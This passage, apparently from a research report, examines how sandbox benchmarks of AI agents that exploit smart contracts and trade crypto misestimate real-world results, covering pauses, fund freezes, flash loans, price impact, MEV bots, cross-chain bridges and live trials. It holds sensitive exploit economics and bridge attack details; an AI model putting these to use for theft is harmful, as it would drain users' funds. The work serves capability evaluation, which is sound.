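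In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) studied responses to 705 incidents. Some projects let a few key holders stop the contract, others give that power to a council, and others require a vote. The time to contain an attack varied with who held the power. Pauses limited to one account or feature worked no worse than broad ones and were slightly faster at the median.

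A fork includes the contract code for a pause but nobody to trigger it. This hardly matters for a theft that fits into one transaction. If the attack takes several transactions or must deploy a contract first, the sandbox result overstates the attacker's chances, because defenders on the live network might pause the target contract before the theft is complete.

Some newer defences lie outside the contracts, so a fork omits them. Linea, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, uses a single operator to order its transactions. Since January 2026, that operator has been able to simulate each transaction and drop it if it breaks rules written by the projects. For example, a project can forbid a healthy loan from becoming unsafe within one transaction. Anvil would execute an exploit that broke this rule, even though Linea would never include it.

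An attacker can also steal funds but earn nothing if they are later frozen. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains in which 16 could already freeze funds. Sui, one of them, froze $162 million after the theft from the exchange Cetus in 2025. A harness that reads the attacker's balance at the end of the run can't account for a freeze the next day. SCONE-bench avoids part of this problem by counting only native coins, because ether, unlike USDC, has no issuer who can block an address.

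Whoever runs the agent loses as much when a rescuer takes the funds first as when a thief does. In 2023, a trader's bot got ahead of an attack on the exchange Curve and recovered $5.4 million, which the trader returned, according to Fortune (2023). SEAL's *Whitehat Rescues* lists 24 rescues worth $77.7 million. The list must be incomplete, since Shou and colleagues report 28 rescues worth $11.2 million in two months with their own tool. Rescues are still small compared with the $940 million lost in the first half of 2026 alone, according to *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026).

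### A million ether to start with

Xiao and colleagues give each agent on Ethereum a million ether, which was worth about $3.2 billion on the day of the Makina theft. This is harmless only if a flash loan could replace it. For that, the exploit must need the money only within a single transaction, and lenders on that chain must have enough of the right token. The Makina theft met both conditions. The bot borrowed 280 million USDC from two lenders and repaid it in the same transaction. At a fee of 0.05%, a loan of that size would cost $140,000, or about 3% of what the bot took.

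The fee matters more when the gain is small relative to the amount borrowed. Suppose an exploit uses 10,000 ether and gains 1 ether. It passes SCONE-bench's threshold of 0.1 ether, which doesn't account for how much capital the exploit used. But if the attacker borrowed the 10,000 ether at a fee of 0.05%, they would pay 5 ether and lose 4 ether overall.

Arranging a loan takes skill even when the loan would be cheap, as shown by the failures of the agents that Peng and colleagues tested. An agent that starts with a large balance can skip some of this work, so its success is weaker evidence that it could have managed without the money. Testers could easily check this by rerunning each successful exploit with only enough ether for gas.

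A thief's profit also depends on whether anyone will buy what the exploit produces. Protos describes an attack in which a project called SynapLogic lost $186,000, but the thief seems to have made only $88,000 because nobody would buy the tokens the exploit had created. SCONE-bench handles this well by counting only native coins, so the agent has to sell everything else on the forked exchanges at whatever price they give. Cheng and colleagues then convert the result to dollars at the rate on the day of the real theft. That is reasonable for 1,299 ether, since a sale of that size would barely move the world price.

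### Prices that respond to trades

Price impact is a bigger problem for agents that trade for a living. Many exchanges on Ethereum are pools of two tokens, with reserves x and y, and set prices so that x × y stays constant. Someone who sells an amount d of the first token receives

y × d / (x + d)

of the second, before fees. If a pool holds 1,000 ether and 3 million USDC, the price starts at $3,000. Selling 10 ether brings in $29,703, which is 1% less than the starting price would suggest. Selling 100 brings in $272,727, or 9% less.

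A test that replays recorded prices ignores this, because the record shows what happened without the agent. A fork calculates the impact exactly but has nobody to trade the price back. Here is what an agent would receive for 100 ether, sold in ten equal lots:

| Test condition | Proceeds before fees |
|---|---|
| Replayed prices | $300,000 |
| Fork with no other traders | $272,727 |
| Live chain, if others restore the pool between lots | $297,030 |

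Replay overstates the agent's result here, and the fork understates it. Splitting the order gains nothing on the fork, so an agent might learn not to do it, even though splitting it over time would have earned about $24,000 on a live chain. Exchange fees, which would be $800 to $900 at a 0.3% rate, reduce all three figures.

The third figure also rests on the assumption that other traders are helpful, but some look for trades to exploit. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) counted 3,126 private transactions that bots sandwiched in November and December 2024. Victims lost $131 on average. The danger depends heavily on the chain. Heimbach and colleagues found 28 million sandwiches on Solana over three years and none by persistent attackers on Arbitrum, so a simulated rival copied from one chain may be quite wrong for another.

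*When AI Agents Meet MEV* (2026) argues that AI agents are unusually easy to exploit because they behave regularly. If an agent checks prices at fixed intervals and buys whenever a gap exceeds some threshold, a bot can predict the order and buy first. Say the agent spends $30,000 and expects to make 0.5%, or $150. If the bot raises the price by 0.6%, the agent pays $180 extra and loses $30. The argument is theoretical, but Heimbach and colleagues found real attacks on Base, another chain built on Ethereum. The victims were so predictable that the bot didn't need to see their pending transactions, so hiding those transactions in private channels doesn't protect against such attacks.

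Replayed data can't show how rivals would react to an agent, since the bots in the record were responding to other people. A strategy may earn steadily on a year of old prices, then start losing within days of going live, once somebody notices the pattern.

### From simulated gain to expected live gain

For an exploit that works on a fork, the expected gain on the live chain is roughly

E = p × G − F − K − M

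G is the simulated gain and p is the chance of completing the theft before a rival or defender intervenes. F is the average payment to builders and validators, K is the average cost of capital, and M is the cost of running the model, including searches that found nothing.

A realistic value for G is $413,000, the median loss across 135 incidents in the ack3 dataset in the first half of 2026. Some of those incidents involved stolen keys or fake messages, so the figure is only a proxy for what a code flaw would yield. An agent using a private channel is assumed to win half the time and to give up 20% of the takings when it does, which is about the validator's share at Makina. In public bidding, the agent is assumed to have the same chance as each of six bots, and the winner is assumed to pay 80% of the takings, as in the $3,000 experiment. The median theft needs a flash loan of $10 million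 at 0.05%, with the fee due only on success. M is $1,738, the cost of GPT-5 for each flaw it found in 2025. The last column replaces the median loss with the average gain from that search and includes no loan.

| | Median theft, private | Median theft, public bidding | Average find in the 2025 search, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated gain, G | $413,000 | $413,000 | $1,847 |
| Chance of winning, p | 1/2 | 1/7 | 1/2 |
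| p × G | $206,500 | $59,000 | $924 |
| Builders and validators, F | $41,300 | $47,200 | $185 |
| Capital, K | $2,500 | $714 | $0 |
| Model, M | $1,738 | $1,738 | $1,738 |
| Expected gain, E | $160,962 | $9,348 | −$999 |

Xiao and colleagues calculated an average profit of $109, which competition turns into a loss. Even if the agent won every race, paying out a fifth of its takings would leave it with an average loss of $260. The median theft stays profitable in both cases, but public bidding leaves only about 2% of the simulated gain.

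The model cost is the weakest assumption for the larger thefts, because the 2025 search found only small flaws. If flaws worth $413,000 were a hundred times rarer and each search cost the same, M would be $173,800 and the private case would show a loss of about $11,000.

Nobody has measured p for AI agents. The closest evidence comes from Shou and colleagues' sample, in which bots intercepted 18 of the 158 attack transactions. If an agent did as well as those attackers, p would be 89% and the private case in the table would yield about $287,000. But the sample includes only documented attack transactions, so it leaves out people who were still working on an exploit when somebody else emptied the contract.

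## Activity that spans several blockchains

The Makina theft took place entirely on Ethereum, so a fork of Ethereum contains every contract the thief used. Movements of money between blockchains are harder to copy. A contract on Ethereum can't read the state of Solana or BNB Chain, so it has to rely on a report from outside. A bridge uses such reports to release or create assets on one blockchain in response to an event on another. None of the three benchmarks includes a working bridge, because each task runs on a single chain.

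### How a bridge works

Suppose Alice wants to move 10 tokens from chain A to chain B. Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, and Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Verification Vulnerabilities in Cross-chain Bridges*, describe much the same process:

1. Alice sends her tokens to the bridge's contract on chain A. The contract locks them and records a message with the amount, the recipient and the destination.
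2. Messengers, which are programs that run outside both chains, read the message from a chain A node. They wait until the block is final, meaning that the network will no longer drop it.
3. The messengers sign the message, or assemble a proof that chain A contains it, and send the result to the bridge's contract on chain B.
4. That contract checks the evidence and makes sure nobody has used the message before. It then creates 10 copies of the token for Alice.
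5. To go back, Alice has the copies destroyed on chain B, and the same process in reverse unlocks the originals.

Some bridges destroy the token on chain A and issue it again on chain B, and others pay Alice from funds they already hold there. The evidence in step 4 also varies:

| Evidence | What the contract on chain B checks | What a sandbox lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures (Wormhole) | Enough approved messengers have signed | The messengers' private keys |
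| Light client (Rainbow Bridge) | Chain A's validators confirmed a block that contains the message | Real validators to confirm the sandbox's blocks |
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkBridge) | A short mathematical proof about chain A's state | The proving software and genuine chain A data to put into it |
| Challenge period (Nomad) | Nobody objected within a set time | Watchers who would object |

A fork of chain B includes the contract that does the checking but nothing from the first three steps. An agent working there can't tell whether the tokens on chain B are backed. The operator of one bridge, EvoDeFi, issued 83 million against backing of 10.6 million, and nobody could have found the shortfall by looking at the issued tokens alone.

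### Two forks are not yet a bridge

Testers could use Foundry to fork the chains at both ends of a bridge, but nothing would carry messages between the two forks.

The forks also have to match in time. If the fork of chain A is a minute older than the fork of chain B, chain B may already have paid out on a message that chain A has not sent yet. A real theft can leave the same mismatch. After the KelpDAO bridge theft in April 2026, BlockSec found that Ethereum had accepted message 308, although the source chain, Unichain, had sent messages only up to 307. On badly matched forks, an agent could therefore mistake an ordinary transfer for a forgery. Most bridges carry traffic both ways, so testers can't avoid this by always making one fork slightly newer. If they later change the clock, they have to move both chains by the same amount of time and add the right number of blocks to each.

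Testers must also decide which chains to include. A token on n chains has n(n − 1) possible routes, counting each direction separately. The 37 tokens that Ahmadvand and colleagues examined had 190 deployments on 16 chains, with 798 routes between them. If all of a token's deployments share one reserve, a flaw in any of them can empty it. Testers who supply only two forks therefore reveal which chains the agent should search.

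Even with the right pair of forks, nothing happens on chain B when the agent locks tokens on chain A, because the real messengers monitor the live chain. Testers can write a mock messenger that reads one fork, signs the message with a test key and delivers it to the other. The contract on chain B will reject the test key unless the testers use Anvil's special commands to add it to the list of approved signers or to fake the signature check.

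Adding the key is better than faking the signature check, because the checking code still runs. In 2022 an attacker took about $320 million from Wormhole through a bug in its signature-checking code, which let them create tokens without valid signatures. A harness that faked the check would not have included that bug.

A mock messenger also never forges messages, always has correct data and stays online, unless the testers decide otherwise. If it simulates several signers, they may be more independent than the real ones. AFX, a trading service, had seven validators for its bridge and required two thirds of them to approve a transfer. But AFX ran all seven through one internal control system, and in July 2026 an attacker used that system to compromise five of them, causing a $24 million loss. A test with seven separate keys would have made the bridge look much harder to rob than it was.

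Delivery times between chains also matter. Ahmadvand and colleagues recommend that messengers wait for an Ethereum block to become final or for at least 12 confirmations, which take about two and a half minutes. A payment agent tested only with a mock messenger that delivers instantly has never encountered money that has left one chain but not yet reached the other. On live chains, it might decide that the payment had failed and send it again, though nobody seems to have tested this.

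Some bridges limit how much can leave in a given period. Ahmadvand and colleagues calculate the most a thief can take as

loss ≤ min{V, C₀ + rΔ}

where V is the value at risk, C₀ is the initial allowance, r is the rate at which it refills, and Δ is the time until somebody stops the bridge. With a $1 million allowance, a refill of $1 million a day and a stop after one hour, the thief gets at most $1.04 million. On a fork, nobody stops the bridge. An agent that could move the clock forward 30 days might take $31 million from the same contract, if it held that much.

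### Three thefts and what a sandbox could reproduce

The CrossCurve bridge lost about $3 million in early 2026. According to The Block's *CrossCurve bridge exploited for approximately $3 million across multiple chains*, anyone could send a forged message to one of its receiving contracts and bypass the check on the message's origin, after which the contract released tokens. Halborn's *Explained* calls this a classic bridge exploit because the receiving contract alone determines whether a message is legitimate.

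A fork of a single chain would be enough to reproduce the CrossCurve exploit. The attacker's forged message didn't depend on a real event on another chain, so the test wouldn't need the source chain or the messengers. However, the attacker repeated the theft on several chains, so an agent on one fork could take only the part of the $3 million held on that chain.

The theft from the Verus-Ethereum bridge in May 2026 would have been much harder to test, although it also resulted from a flaw in code. Protos' *Bridge hacks back in vogue* (2026) cites the security company Blockaid, which found that three of the bridge's checks worked but that nothing compared the payouts on Ethereum with the transaction on Verus. The attacker spent about $10 and took more than $11 million. To reproduce the theft on a fork of Ethereum, an agent would need an accepted message from Verus. It has no way to obtain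 one, so it would score zero even if it understood the flaw. A second Anvil fork wouldn't help, because Verus doesn't use the EVM.

KelpDAO, which issues rsETH, a token backed by staked ether, lost far more. Its bridge used a messaging system from the company LayerZero and needed only one verifier, run by LayerZero, to approve a transfer. LayerZero reports that an attacker deceived one of its developers in March 2026 and got into its cloud systems. In April the attacker fed the verifier false data about the source chain, and the verifier signed a message for a transfer that had never happened. The bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

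Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) points out that the contract worked as its developers had designed it. The weakness was a setting that required only one verifier. That setting was public, so an agent on a fork could have found it before the theft.

A sandbox test would provide very little evidence about whether the agent could then have carried out the theft. The theft would be trivial if a mock verifier signed anything the agent sent, and impossible if it signed only for real transfers, so the testers would have decided the result when they wrote the mock. A fair test would have to include the verifier's servers, its data sources and perhaps the people who ran them, which goes well beyond a test of smart contracts.

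The companies disagreed about what was at fault. Kelp DAO blamed third-party infrastructure in its *Incident Response* (2026). According to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*, LayerZero first blamed Kelp DAO's choice of a single verifier but later conceded that it should not have let its own verifier serve as the only one for high-value transfers.

The security council of Arbitrum, another chain, froze about $71 million, roughly a quarter of the stolen funds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Blamed for $290m KelpDAO Crypto Heist*.

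### How much money thieves take from bridges

Ahmadvand and colleagues, who work for the Monad Foundation, catalogued 72 attacks on bridges and near misses from June 2021 to July 2026. They separate flaws in code from what they call posture failures, in which the code worked but the attacker got hold of keys, deceived the messengers or took advantage of a weak set-up. Their entries for the last two years add up as follows:

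| | Thefts | Reported loss | Flaws in code | Posture failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | $27 million | $0 | $27 million |
| January to July 2026 | 22 | $401 million | $76 million | $325 million |
| The same months without KelpDAO | 21 | $109 million | $76 million | $33 million |

The catalogue's total for 2026 is $336 million. Protos cites a PeckShield estimate of almost $329 million by mid-May, which is fairly close and covers about the same period.

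Bridges account for a large share of all theft losses. The catalogue lists $359 million in bridge losses for the first half of 2026, equal to about 38% of the $940 million in the ack3 dataset for that period. The two datasets may count losses differently, and KelpDAO again makes up most of the bridge total.

Since 2023, posture failures have caused 88% of the bridge losses in the catalogue, but the last row of the table suggests that tests of contract code still matter for bridges. Apart from KelpDAO, most of the money lost in 2026, $76 million, was stolen through flaws in code. That figure includes $16 million from THORChain and Gravity Bridge, where attackers obtained signing keys. Ahmadvand and colleagues attribute the THORChain theft to a flaw in signing software, and the cause at Gravity Bridge is undocumented. Without those two, the code flaws still account for $60 million, over half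 of what thieves took from bridges other than KelpDAO that year.

Wang and colleagues classify KelpDAO differently, counting it among 11 attacks that involved verification flaws and caused total losses of about $330 million. Both classifications are defensible, since the bridge accepted a false message because one verifier had approved it. For a sandbox, it matters more whether the theft could have been carried out using only blockchain transactions, which was possible for CrossCurve but not for KelpDAO.

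SCONE-bench excludes thefts that relied on stolen keys or deceived staff. To apply this rule, three language models used the exploit script and web searches to classify whether each past theft was within an agent's capabilities, according to the benchmark's code repository, safety-research's *SCONE-bench*. People reviewed the cases where the classifications differed.

The exclusion is sensible for a test of contract skills, but it leaves out some of the largest thefts. Runtime Verification describes a $285 million theft from the trading service Drift in April 2026, after attackers spent weeks deceiving the people who held its keys. The Drift and KelpDAO thefts, which both began with deceived people, took $577 million in one month. A SCONE-bench score can't be used to estimate how much agents would add to such losses.

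An agent could still help a thief choose a target. Ahmadvand and colleagues found that public chain data had revealed the weakness in 21 of 29 posture failures before the attack. These 21 accounted for $1.34 billion of the $1.59 billion lost. The researchers also gave an AI agent the contract addresses of eight robbed bridges and access to the blockchain state from before each theft, and it named a relevant weakness in all eight.

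That result is less impressive than it sounds because the agent had a checklist that Ahmadvand and colleagues had drawn up from past thefts. The eight cases also included no bridges that had stayed safe, so they can't be used to measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Four of the eight weaknesses were missing withdrawal limits, which affect how much a thief can take but not whether the thief can get in. Finding out that a single key controls a bridge is also much easier than stealing the key.

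### Cross-chain flaws in code

The best-documented test of agents on a cross-chain flaw concerns the Coinbase Smart Wallet, a contract that holds a user's money and can have several owners. The signatures on a few instructions, including the one to remove an owner, don't name a chain, so the same signed instruction works on every chain. The flaw is that the removal instruction identifies the owner by position in a list, and the list can differ between chains.

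Suppose Alice's wallet lists her laptop as the first owner and her old phone as the second on chain A, but the reverse on chain B. She signs an instruction to remove the second owner, which removes the phone on chain A. If somebody submits the same instruction on chain B, it removes the laptop and leaves the old phone in control.

Peng and colleagues gave this task to 26 agent configurations, and only one, with Claude Opus 4.6, found the flaw. It recommended removing owners by identity instead of position, which matches the actual repair. Sixteen of the configurations used variants of OpenAI's models, so the 26 results aren't independent. Most configurations ran only once, and Opus 4.6 might not find the flaw every time.

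A sandbox with two chains would probably have helped. This flaw involves no messengers, because the user has already signed the instruction. An agent could submit it on both chains, then check the owners and see that the wrong one had gone. It would still have to think to try this, although a second chain would be a fairly strong hint.

Testing on two chains could also have settled the dispute over one of EVMbench's findings for Tempo. According to EVMbench, a severe flaw lets someone reuse a voucher, a signed promise of payment, on another Tempo network. OpenZeppelin judged the finding invalid because the signature covers the chain's ID number. A tester could have signed a voucher on one chain, submitted it on another and watched the contract reject it.

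Even this simple test could give the wrong answer. Two clean Anvil chains have the same ID number unless the testers change it, and a contract deployed in the same way on both will have the same address. The second contract would then accept the voucher, and the testers would report a flaw that doesn't exist on the live networks.

Peng and colleagues say that neither EVMbench nor their own set of 22 thefts includes cross-chain interactions. The Coinbase task tests whether an agent can spot a cross-chain problem in code, not whether it can act on two chains, so it is not really an exception.

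Wang and colleagues examined 588 audit reports on 36 bridge projects and classified 1,482 of the 6,069 findings, about a quarter, as flaws in verifying data from another chain. Nearly half of these involved failing to reject malformed or unsupported input. Another 144 involved reusing messages, proofs or signatures, as in the Coinbase and Tempo cases.

Wang and colleagues then tested four language models on 11 types of flaw. The best model scored 51.2% on Macro-F1, an average across the types that falls with both missed flaws and false alarms. Always reporting every type of flaw would have scored 29.3%, and two of the four models did no better. The researchers attribute most of the errors to missing context about other components and to weak reasoning about how the chains interact. An agent that can open the other contracts and run code might do better, so the result is only a rough guide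 to what agents can do.

### Chains that behave differently

CyberChainBench's nine chains all run the EVM, but a generic EVM sandbox doesn't reproduce everything about them. A fork copies a chain's contracts and balances, while some important functions, called precompiles, are built into the software that the chain's nodes run. In January 2026, SagaEVM lost $7 million through forged deposits that came in through its own precompile. Anvil would not include that precompile unless the testers added it, so an agent on an ordinary fork could not have attempted the attack.

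Addresses can also change on the way between chains. Some chains built on top of Ethereum alter a contract's address when it sends them a message, so that nobody confuses it with an unrelated contract at the same address on their own chain. Wang and colleagues describe an audit finding in which a bridge checked whether the original address had permission and then altered the address before acting on the message, which might have let restricted requests through. A mock messenger that passed addresses along unchanged would hide this flaw.

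The right waiting time also differs between chains. On some, one confirmation is enough because blocks are final immediately. On Ethereum, a messenger that acted after one confirmation could release money for a deposit that later disappeared in a reorganisation. Testers who use one waiting rule for every chain may add a flaw that the real bridge doesn't have or remove a real one.

Anvil can't run many of the chains that bridges connect. At least seven of the 22 bridge thefts in 2026 involved Verus, Cardano, Solana, Bitcoin, TON or a Cosmos-family chain, none of which is a standard EVM chain. Testers can often fork the Ethereum side of such a bridge, but they need different software or another mock for the other side.

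### Missed thefts and missed difficulties

Single-chain tests miss some thefts that agents might be able to carry out. In the first seven months of 2026, thieves took $60 million from bridges through code flaws, well above the $35 million that Mythos Preview took in simulation from that year's contracts. Some of the $60 million would be within reach of a single-chain test, as CrossCurve was. Ahmadvand and colleagues don't sort the thefts by how many chains a test would need, so the amount that requires a second chain is unknown.

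The same tests also leave out some of the work that makes these attacks difficult. On live chains, an agent attacking a bridge may have to compare records on several networks, hold money for fees on each, wait for messages and handle a transfer that stops halfway. The low scores on the Coinbase task and in Wang and colleagues' study suggest that many models struggle even to recognise the flaws. Adding bridges to a benchmark would probably raise the amount stolen in simulation and lower the success rate, as would adding attacks that take days.

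Whether the KelpDAO money counts as a missed opportunity or as proof of difficulty depends on whether an agent could deceive a developer and break into a company's servers. Contract benchmarks test neither ability, so the money doesn't belong in this comparison.

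## Ways to narrow the gap and what each costs

Testers can put back much of what a clean local chain leaves out. The options range from a better copy of the chain to trades with real money:

| Remedy | What it restores | Repeatable? | Main expense | Danger to other people's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still fork | Code, balances and settings | Yes | Access to an archive node | Low |
| Moving fork | Passing time and recorded activity | Mostly | Runs in real time | Low |
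| Simulated rivals | Competition and defence | Yes, with fixed rules | Building and calibrating them | Low |
| Several local chains | Messages between chains | Yes | A messenger for each bridge | Low |
| Shadow fork | Current traffic | No | A private network of nodes | Serious if an exploit leaks |
| Public test network | Real block times and strangers | No | Very little | Low |
| Forecasting test | Targets nobody has robbed yet | No | Model fees and disclosure | Serious if the findings leak |
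| Live trial | Real money and real opponents | No | The money lost | High without strict limits |

### A fork in place of a clean chain

Replacing a clean chain with a fork of a real one is the easiest improvement, since Foundry already supports it and Peng and colleagues did it without replacing EVMbench's harness. The fork gives the sandbox the real chain's accumulated code and balances, but it doesn't simulate the passage of time or add rivals or a second chain.

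Repeating a run exactly depends on the remote node, because an agent will need it again whenever it looks at a contract that no earlier run touched. A team that wants its benchmark to work in five years should therefore keep its own archive node.

Forks also carry a risk that clean chains mostly avoid: a transaction signed for a recent fork may be valid on the live chain too, because both use the same ID number. If a working exploit leaked, a bot could copy it even if the agent's own account held no real ether. A filter that lets agents read from a remote node must also block requests to submit transactions, because the same node usually accepts both kinds of request.

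### A fork that keeps moving

A harness can make a fork move by fetching the transactions that followed the chosen block and executing them on the live chain's schedule, though none of the three benchmarks does this. While the agent reads code, prices change, price services post updates, and depositors add and withdraw funds as they did at the time. If the fork starts a day before a known theft, the thief's transaction executes a day into the run, and an agent that takes longer finds the contract empty.

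Huang and colleagues replay old transactions to check repairs. The original theft must fail on the repaired contract, and ordinary customers' past transactions must still succeed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs were the worst, even though they blocked the theft in 93 of 94 cases, more than any other model's. Only one of them let all the customers' transactions through, and the test would have ranked them first if it had replayed only the thefts.

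Replay becomes unreliable once the agent changes the state. Suppose an exchange pool holds 1,000 ether and 3 million USDC, and a recorded customer sold 10 ether for $29,703 but would have refused anything below $29,400. If the agent sells 100 ether first, the customer would get only $24,570, so the recorded sale reverts. On the live chain, other traders would soon have bought the cheap ether, and the sale would probably have gone through. The record contains no such purchases because the price didn't fall in the recorded history.

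One failed transaction can block later ones from the same account. Ethereum numbers each account's transactions and accepts them only in order. A reverted transaction still uses up its number, so the next one can follow. But suppose the agent empties a contract and a customer's recorded withdrawal fails. If the customer needed that money to pay for gas, the chain can't include their next transaction or any after it.

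When replaying recorded transactions, the harness can count how many end differently from the record. The count stays at zero until the agent acts, so replay works well for the reading and planning stage. It also works for a theft in one transaction, because later events don't affect the result. For an attack that lasts several days, replay becomes less reliable with every step.

Model speed also affects the score. An agent could beat the recorded thief when the model provider's servers are quiet but lose when they are busy. Testers could make the runs more repeatable by advancing the chain's clock by a fixed amount for each word the model generates, but the test would then no longer measure the model's real speed.

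### Simulated rivals and defenders

A tester can add programs that respond to the agent, which recorded transactions can't do. One way is to set Anvil to produce blocks at intervals, so that transactions wait in a queue, and run a bot that copies the profitable ones, as the APE tool does. Another program can trade exchange pools back to the outside price, which corrects the main fault of replaying recorded transactions.

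The harness should also offer a private channel that the bot can't read, because an agent restricted to the public queue would be copied more often than a competent thief is.

A defender can be a simple pause rule. If an attack takes one transaction in each of n blocks, and after every block but the last there is a chance q that someone pauses the contract, the attack succeeds with probability

(1 − q)^(n − 1)

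When q is 10%, an attack of one transaction always succeeds, an attack of three succeeds 81% of the time, and an attack of ten succeeds 39% of the time.

Testers choose q and the bot's speed, and can get almost any score by changing them. They can check their settings against past incidents. A simulated bot is too weak if, on a fork, it can't copy the Makina exploit as the real searcher did, and too strong if it intercepts nearly every private transaction. Testers should report scores for several settings, since nobody knows the right one.

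Rivals that follow fixed rules are cheap and repeatable, but an agent could learn to beat those particular rules. AI agents would be less predictable rivals, but they would multiply the model fees and make it harder to tell whether a score changed because the agent being tested improved or because its rivals got worse.

### Several local chains with working messengers

Optimism's tool Supersim supplies the messengers that a pair of ordinary forks lacks. According to its documentation, one command starts three Anvil chains, one standing in for Ethereum and two for chains built on top of it. Each chain has its own ID number, which avoids the false alarms that can arise when two local chains share an ID.

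A user can deposit ether into the bridge contract on the Ethereum stand-in and receive it on either of the two upper chains. Moving a token between the upper chains takes two transactions, one to send it and one to deliver it. Supersim can send the delivery transaction automatically. If the tester leaves this option off, the agent has to notice that the token has left one chain without reaching the other, and finish the transfer itself.

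Supersim can also fork live chains, including Base. The tester chooses an Ethereum block, and the tool works out the matching block on each of the other chains. This prevents mismatched forks from making an ordinary transfer look like a forgery.

For finer control, *End-to-End Multichain Testing with Relayer.sol* (Shalts) presents a helper that delivers all or only some of the messages in a Foundry test. A tester could withhold one message and see whether a payment agent waits, investigates or pays again.

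Supersim costs little to run and puts no real money at risk, but it covers only chains that share Optimism's design. It includes none of the non-EVM chains involved in many bridge thefts. Its messenger passes on only genuine messages, so it couldn't have reproduced the KelpDAO theft. Its documentation still lists withdrawals to Ethereum as "coming soon." Optimism's *Supersim Multichain Development Environment* also warns that the messaging system between the upper chains is still in development and not ready for production. Any flaw an agent found in that system would therefore expose little or no live money to theft.

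### Shadow forks

Ethereum developers rehearsed the 2022 Merge with shadow forks. They set a few nodes to switch to the new rules at a chosen point and continue from the live chain's history as a private network. The other nodes ignored the new chain, as Alchemy's *What is a shadow fork?* explains, but transactions from the live network could still reach it. The first shadow fork of the main network, on 11 April 2022, quickly exposed what Fortune (2022) described as seemingly minor issues in two node programs, Nethermind and Besu.

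Blockworks counted six shadow forks by early June, and The Defiant reported that developers planned 20. A node needs one program to execute transactions and another to agree on blocks with other nodes, and developers wanted to try every pairing of the four execution programs and five consensus programs.

A shadow fork can also include the market for blocks. Flashbots' *Successful MEV-boost testing through Goerli Shadow Fork 6 merge!* describes a rehearsal on a copy of Goerli, which was then a public test network. In the rehearsal, 9,100 validators connected to a Flashbots service that relays builders' blocks, and they received blocks from it throughout the simulated Merge.

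For testing agents, the main advantage of a shadow fork over a recorded moving fork is that the agent can't look up the real thief's transaction or remember it from training, because it hasn't happened yet. But the people sending the transactions are responding to the live chain, so once the agent acts, a shadow fork diverges in the same way as a replay. This was acceptable in the Merge rehearsals because developers were checking whether the software worked, not how traders would respond to an attack.

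A shadow fork is also hard to repeat unless the testers save the traffic, which turns it into a moving fork. Running a shadow fork costs more than running a single Anvil process because it needs several full nodes. It is also more dangerous because those nodes need a feed of live transactions. If the feed also carries transactions outwards, the agent's exploit could reach the live pool while the target is still vulnerable, so the feed must only carry transactions inwards.

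### Public test networks

Public test networks such as Hoodi are almost free to use, and an agent there can't skip a waiting period or reset the chain after a mistake.

Coins on test networks are worthless, which changes how people behave. On Ethereum, a bot that stands to gain 1 ether has no reason to bid more than 1 ether for a place in the block. On a test network, it could bid a thousand without losing anything of value, though more likely its operator won't bother to run it there. Exchange prices can stay far from the real ones because nobody earns money by correcting them. Few people will watch a contract for attacks when its deposits are worthless.

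Testers could restore some of the incentive by paying real prizes for captured test coins. They would then measure competition among the people who entered the contest, probably with less money at stake than in a large theft.

Test networks can also have different rules from the live chain. For example, Hoodi's gas charges will probably differ from the live chain's for over a month after Hoodi adopts Ethereum's next upgrade.

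### Forecasting tests

In a forecasting test, agents search contracts that are in use and have no known flaws. The testers work on a private fork, record what each agent found and how much it could take, and publish a hash of the record so that any later change can be detected. They then warn the developers and follow what happens on the live chain.

The search through 2,849 contracts was a small, informal version of this. It also showed how hard disclosure can be. Xiao and colleagues found no way to contact the developer of one contract, and a thief then stole from it.

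Disclosing a flaw interferes with the measurement. If the developers repair it, nobody will steal the money, but testers can't ethically keep quiet to see whether somebody does. Confirmation by the developers is therefore the most useful outcome to count. If nothing happens, the finding may be false or people may have overlooked it.

A rescue could provide stronger evidence if the rescuers ran the agent's script, changed only to send the money to a safe address. The testers could then compare the amount recovered with the amount the script took in simulation. But the rescuers would need a legal basis for moving users' money, and the developers' permission alone may not be enough.

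Testers can measure misses without this conflict by recording the contracts in which the agent found nothing, then later checking whether thieves robbed any of them through a flaw that was already there when the agent looked. The agent had no finding to disclose in those contracts, so disclosure can't have changed the result.

At $1,738 in model fees for each flaw, 30 findings would cost about $52,000. If half of them proved correct, the 95% margin of error on that share would be about 18 percentage points. If the agents found flaws as often as in the 2025 search, they would have to examine roughly 43,000 contracts, fifteen times as many as that search covered, so testers would need to include several chains or loosen the criteria for choosing contracts. More capable models would probably find flaws more often, which would make the test cheaper.

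### Live trials with the tester's own contracts

Testers can put their own vulnerable contract on a live chain, fund it with their own money, and let an agent race the bots for it. Shou and colleagues did this with $3,000 and their own transaction. Repeating the experiment with agents would directly measure the chance of getting the money first, which is p in the expected-gain formula.

Thirty trials at $3,000 each would put up to $90,000 at risk and leave the same 18-point margin of error if the agent won half. A hundred trials would cut the margin to about 10 points but put up to $300,000 at risk. The testers keep most of the money when the agent wins without paying much. Smaller deposits would save money but attract fewer rivals, and even $3,000 trials may be a poor guide to the competition for a contract holding millions.

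### Live trading contests

The best-known live test of trading agents is Alpha Arena, from the start-up Nof1. In its first season, which ran for 17 days from 18 October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models could bet on the rise or fall of six popular cryptocurrencies and borrow to enlarge their bets. Every two to three minutes, each model received prices, trading indicators and the state of its account, then returned a decision, a bet size and an exit plan. The models had no news, tools or record of their earlier decisions.

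ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances that Nof1's founder announced:

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

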